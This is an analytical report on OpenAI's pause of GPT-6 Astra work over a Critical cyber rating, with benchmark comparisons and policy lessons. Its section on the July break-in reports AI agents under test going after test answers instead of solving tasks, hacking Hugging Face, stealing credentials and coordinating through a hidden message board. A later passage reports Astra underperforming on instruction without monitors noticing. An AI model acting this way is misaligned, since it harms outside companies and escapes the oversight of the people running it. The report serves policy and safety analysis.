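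The threshold did trigger the second pause. After a few days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded on the night of August 6 that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. The next day, it announced that it was pausing only the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments, limits on network access and better protection of the weights.

OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, which it intended for future versions of Astra. This was the closest OpenAI came to halting training of stronger models. The run restarted on August 28, after OpenAI added new safety and security requirements. On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, and it released the model two days later.

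| Work | Paused | Resumed |
|---|---|---|
| The research model behind most of the break-in, and models derived from it | By July 25 | OpenAI locked the weights away |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | After the break-in | Two weeks later |
| Astra work that fell short of the new controls | August 7 | Piece by piece, as each workload met them |
| The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Before August 18 | August 28 |
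| Some smaller experimental training runs | Before September 1 | Still on hold on September 1 |

The largest run therefore restarted four days before OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical. Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" at Critical only until it has specified adequate safeguards, and by its own account it had done enough by the restart to continue. If OpenAI had waited until it was sure Astra was Critical, instead of applying the "cannot rule out" standard, the halt would have started 25 days later, when most of the work on new controls was already done.

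### What the halt stopped and what carried on

The August 7 pause mainly restricted how OpenAI did its work. A team could go on making Astra more capable once it had moved its experiments into a secure enough environment. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, and it continued smaller training runs to check its safeguards. It still reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the model activity it covered. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

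GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High, remained available throughout, and OpenAI widened access to its hacking abilities. On August 10, three days after the Astra announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol with further training for security work. The title of OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the reason, which is that attackers would soon have such tools and defenders needed them first. Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, now had two tiers. According to Axios, Daybreak Blue offered Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails, and Daybreak Red offered GPT-5.6-Cyber.

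GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of a set of advanced hacking requests, while Sol with Daybreak Blue access completed 2%, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*. Most of that difference is probably because OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less. Even so, the most useful hacking model that a vetted outsider could get from OpenAI became considerably more useful during the halt.

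Other developers also kept going, so the pause did not delay an attacker waiting for a stronger model from another company. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic argued its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause.

OpenAI also decided for itself when to end the halt. Its leadership judged the safeguards sufficient for release, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Outside organisations tested the model, but OpenAI did not need their agreement to go ahead.

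OpenAI argued, in part, that Astra was less likely than Sol to repeat the July break-in. It took the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the break-in and gave the models tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of failures doesn't establish reliability, partly because models may recognise that they are being tested. A drafter who lets good behaviour in tests end a halt would first have to deal with that problem.

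At release, Astra could help with defensive tasks such as reviewing code, but OpenAI blocked more advanced uses such as creating exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers got broader access first.

### The evidence that Astra was Critical

OpenAI used automated benchmarks and longer tests that its experts supervised. The best-known benchmark, ExploitBench, consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model gets five attempts at each flaw, with partial credit for intermediate steps. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning setting.

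OpenAI doubted that score because Astra might have learned about the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. On this set, Astra gained full control much more often than Sol while writing far less text. It also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

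Those two discoveries are better evidence for the rating than the perfect score on ExploitBench. That test gives the model a known flaw and its patch, but the first Critical condition concerns flaws nobody has found yet.

The expert assessments tested that condition. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in. Experts watched for safety and checked the results, but they could not offer ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that escaped the browser's protections. The experts then discovered that this copy lacked some of the defences in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test on a hardened operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours.

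The threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems, but these impressive results cover only two, a browser and an operating system. OpenAI had to judge how far the results generalise. Its judgment is reasonable, because both targets were widely used and Astra also found new flaws in other software. Another company could have used the same wording to conclude that two systems weren't enough.

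The comparison with Sol was less ambiguous.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench: working out how programs function without their source code, best of four trials | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench: breaking software like that used in OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Irregular's FrontierCyber: attacks on real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Irregular's CyScenarioBench: long attacks, average success | 27% | 59% |

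On SRE-Bench, the older model, Sol, solved fewer tasks than Astra despite using about four times as many output tokens. At least on this benchmark, using more tokens did not make up for the difference between the models.

Irregular also found that Astra did not succeed against any fully hardened target in its tests, which fits poorly with the Critical rating. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. Astra did find a new flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine, but one of the browser's main protections was switched off for that test.

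Much of the disagreement may come from how the two organisations ran Astra. OpenAI's experts used Codex at its highest reasoning setting, with web access and up to 64 subagents, which are copies of the model that work on parts of a task. Irregular's tests had no public internet access. The targets also differed, and the two organisations may not mean the same thing by "hardened", so nobody can say how much the setup mattered. But Astra might have fallen below the threshold under a rule that relied only on Irregular's tests, while OpenAI's setup put it above.

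### What "the right tools and access" means for older models

When OpenAI announced the rating, it said that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". The rating therefore describes what Astra can do in a good setup. An ordinary user with the default safeguards would see much less of this ability.

According to OpenAI, Astra with default access completed 2.4% of requests to write an exploit proving that a flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue access, it completed 92%. Sol's rate rose from 5% to 90%. A tester using a standard account would have concluded that both models were nearly useless for this work and ranked Sol slightly ahead.

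OpenAI ran the benchmarks behind the rating with Daybreak Blue access, but even this access doesn't remove every refusal. With it, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the advanced hacking requests that GPT-5.6-Cyber had mostly accepted. In some biology tests, OpenAI counts refusals as successes to get a cautious upper estimate of what a model can do. A drafter could require the same for hacking tests, at least when no version that refuses less is available.

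OpenAI tried several scaffolds and prompts on Astra where it considered them relevant, and again treats the results as a lower bound. That caveat hardly mattered for Astra, because a lower bound above the threshold is enough to trigger a halt. It matters much more for Sol, because if Sol's score is also a lower bound, a High rating doesn't rule out that the model would be Critical in a better setup.

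The browser assessment would help most because it used the strongest setup, but OpenAI reported only Astra's results. Running Sol for 41 hours with 64 subagents would show whether the older model was really below the threshold. Astra needed more than 24 hours to produce its first browser attack, so an earlier test with a shorter limit could easily have missed a similar ability in Sol. AISI's Zero Energy range leaves the same question open.

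Low scores from future models may be harder to trust. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when Astra was instructed to underperform in tests, it could do so without its monitors noticing. AISI found that Astra could follow instructions about how to word its private reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. Neither result shows that Astra hid anything without being told to, and a model that scores at the top of the scale clearly wasn't holding back much. But if a successor scores just below a trigger level, testers won't be able to tell from its reasoning whether it underperformed on purpose.

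### What the July break-in revealed

According to OpenAI's incident report, two models took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. It was about the same size as Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be more persistent and to work better with other agents. The second model was Sol, running with reduced safeguards, and Astra did not take part.

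The agents were supposed to attack practice targets. Some looked for the answers instead, guessed that Hugging Face might have them, and broke in to get them. Less than 13 hours after first running code on one Hugging Face server, they had administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

The agents had also been cooperating, although each was working on a separate task. They had turned an internal software store into a message board, where they left requests, tools and stolen passwords for one another. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that they had attacked the store weeks before the break-in.

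Some of what followed depended on that sharing. One Sol agent took a Hugging Face credential from the message board and used it to read protected test data. On July 19, agents running another unreleased model, from the same family as Astra, found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the software store. A test that gives each agent a fresh, empty environment can't measure this kind of progress.

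But it isn't clear that cooperation was essential. A single agent running the research model was responsible for the main chain of attacks on Hugging Face, and its extra training may have mattered more than the help it got from other agents. Nobody has published a comparison in which the same agents try the same attack without a message board, so we can't tell which mattered more. The best evidence that sharing helps is still Anthropic's experiment with 15 open-source programs.

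The large token budgets probably also played a part. OpenAI gave some agents far more reasoning tokens than its products allow, and agents that worked longer were more likely to join the message board. Impossible tasks made this worse. No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among these. A tester who raises the budget to find a model's limit should therefore expect more attempts to get around the test, and needs stronger isolation before starting.

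Epoch AI thought existing evidence already pointed to this level of ability. AISI's tests support this view, since they had shown models such as Sol carrying out long, multi-step attacks, and OpenAI cited those results when it disclosed the break-in. OpenAI (2026) nevertheless called the incident "unprecedented" and said it implied that abilities seen in tests also applied in real-world settings. Epoch AI's view seems right about individual skills, since the agents mostly did things that tests had measured separately. But the tests hadn't shown a large group of agents combining those skills against a real company without anyone asking them to.

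This creates a problem for OpenAI's ratings. OpenAI concludes in its incident report that agents working together can "successfully attack hardened production environments". That is close to the second Critical condition, which covers new kinds of attack on hardened targets. Yet OpenAI kept Sol's rating at High and named Astra as the first model to reach Critical.

OpenAI could reply that the agents relied partly on passwords other people had left exposed, and that Hugging Face was not hardened in the framework's sense. It could add that the research model carried out most of the attack, and that OpenAI had already shut that model down. These are fair points, but the framework rates one model at a time, and it isn't clear how it should apply to an attack by hundreds of copies of two different models. A drafter should specify that a threshold applies to everything an attacker could run together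 on a given budget, including several models that share their findings.

The break-in also suggests that a halt needs a second kind of trigger. OpenAI received an alert about the agents' activity on June 27, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company later accepted that some early signals could have led to a faster response. If a real break-in had required an immediate review of the models involved, OpenAI might have been examining Astra's family in July, before the benchmark results came in.

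### GPT-6 Cyber

On November 5, OpenAI released a version of Astra further trained for security work. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as a model trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within limits that researchers set. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that OpenAI rated it Critical and initially offered it only to a few approved customers because of concerns about misuse.

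According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), GPT-6 Cyber produced working exploits for 948 known flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, compared with 166 for Sol in the same scaffold. This almost sixfold increase combines the gain from Sol to Astra with the gain from further training. Separating the two would require running the original Astra in that scaffold.

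The ExploitGym scores come closer to doing so. The agents were taking this test in July, and OpenAI has since moved it fully offline.

| Model | ExploitGym score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Cyber (Sol with security training) | 32.1% |
| Astra | 42.4% |
| GPT-6 Cyber (Astra with security training) | 48.5% |

Security training seems to have added about 6 points to Astra's score, less than the gain from the new generation. The security-trained Astra scored about 16 points higher than the security-trained Sol, and the original Astra beat that version of Sol by 10. The comparison is rough because the scores come from separate announcements and the token limits may have differed, but it fits the pattern in other tests, where later work on a model brought gains and a new model brought larger ones.

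A gain of 6 points can be enough to move a model past a threshold. If a rule had set the threshold at 45% on ExploitGym, Astra would have been below it in September and its descendant above it nine weeks later. OpenAI would have had to decide whether to treat the descendant as a new model or as Astra crossing the threshold late.

The answer made no practical difference, because OpenAI had already rated Astra Critical, the highest level for hacking in its framework. Astra's successors could be far more dangerous without crossing another cyber threshold, and the framework would let OpenAI keep training them as long as it judged its safeguards sufficient. A policy that can halt training more than once would need further thresholds above the first, or a new decision before each large training run.
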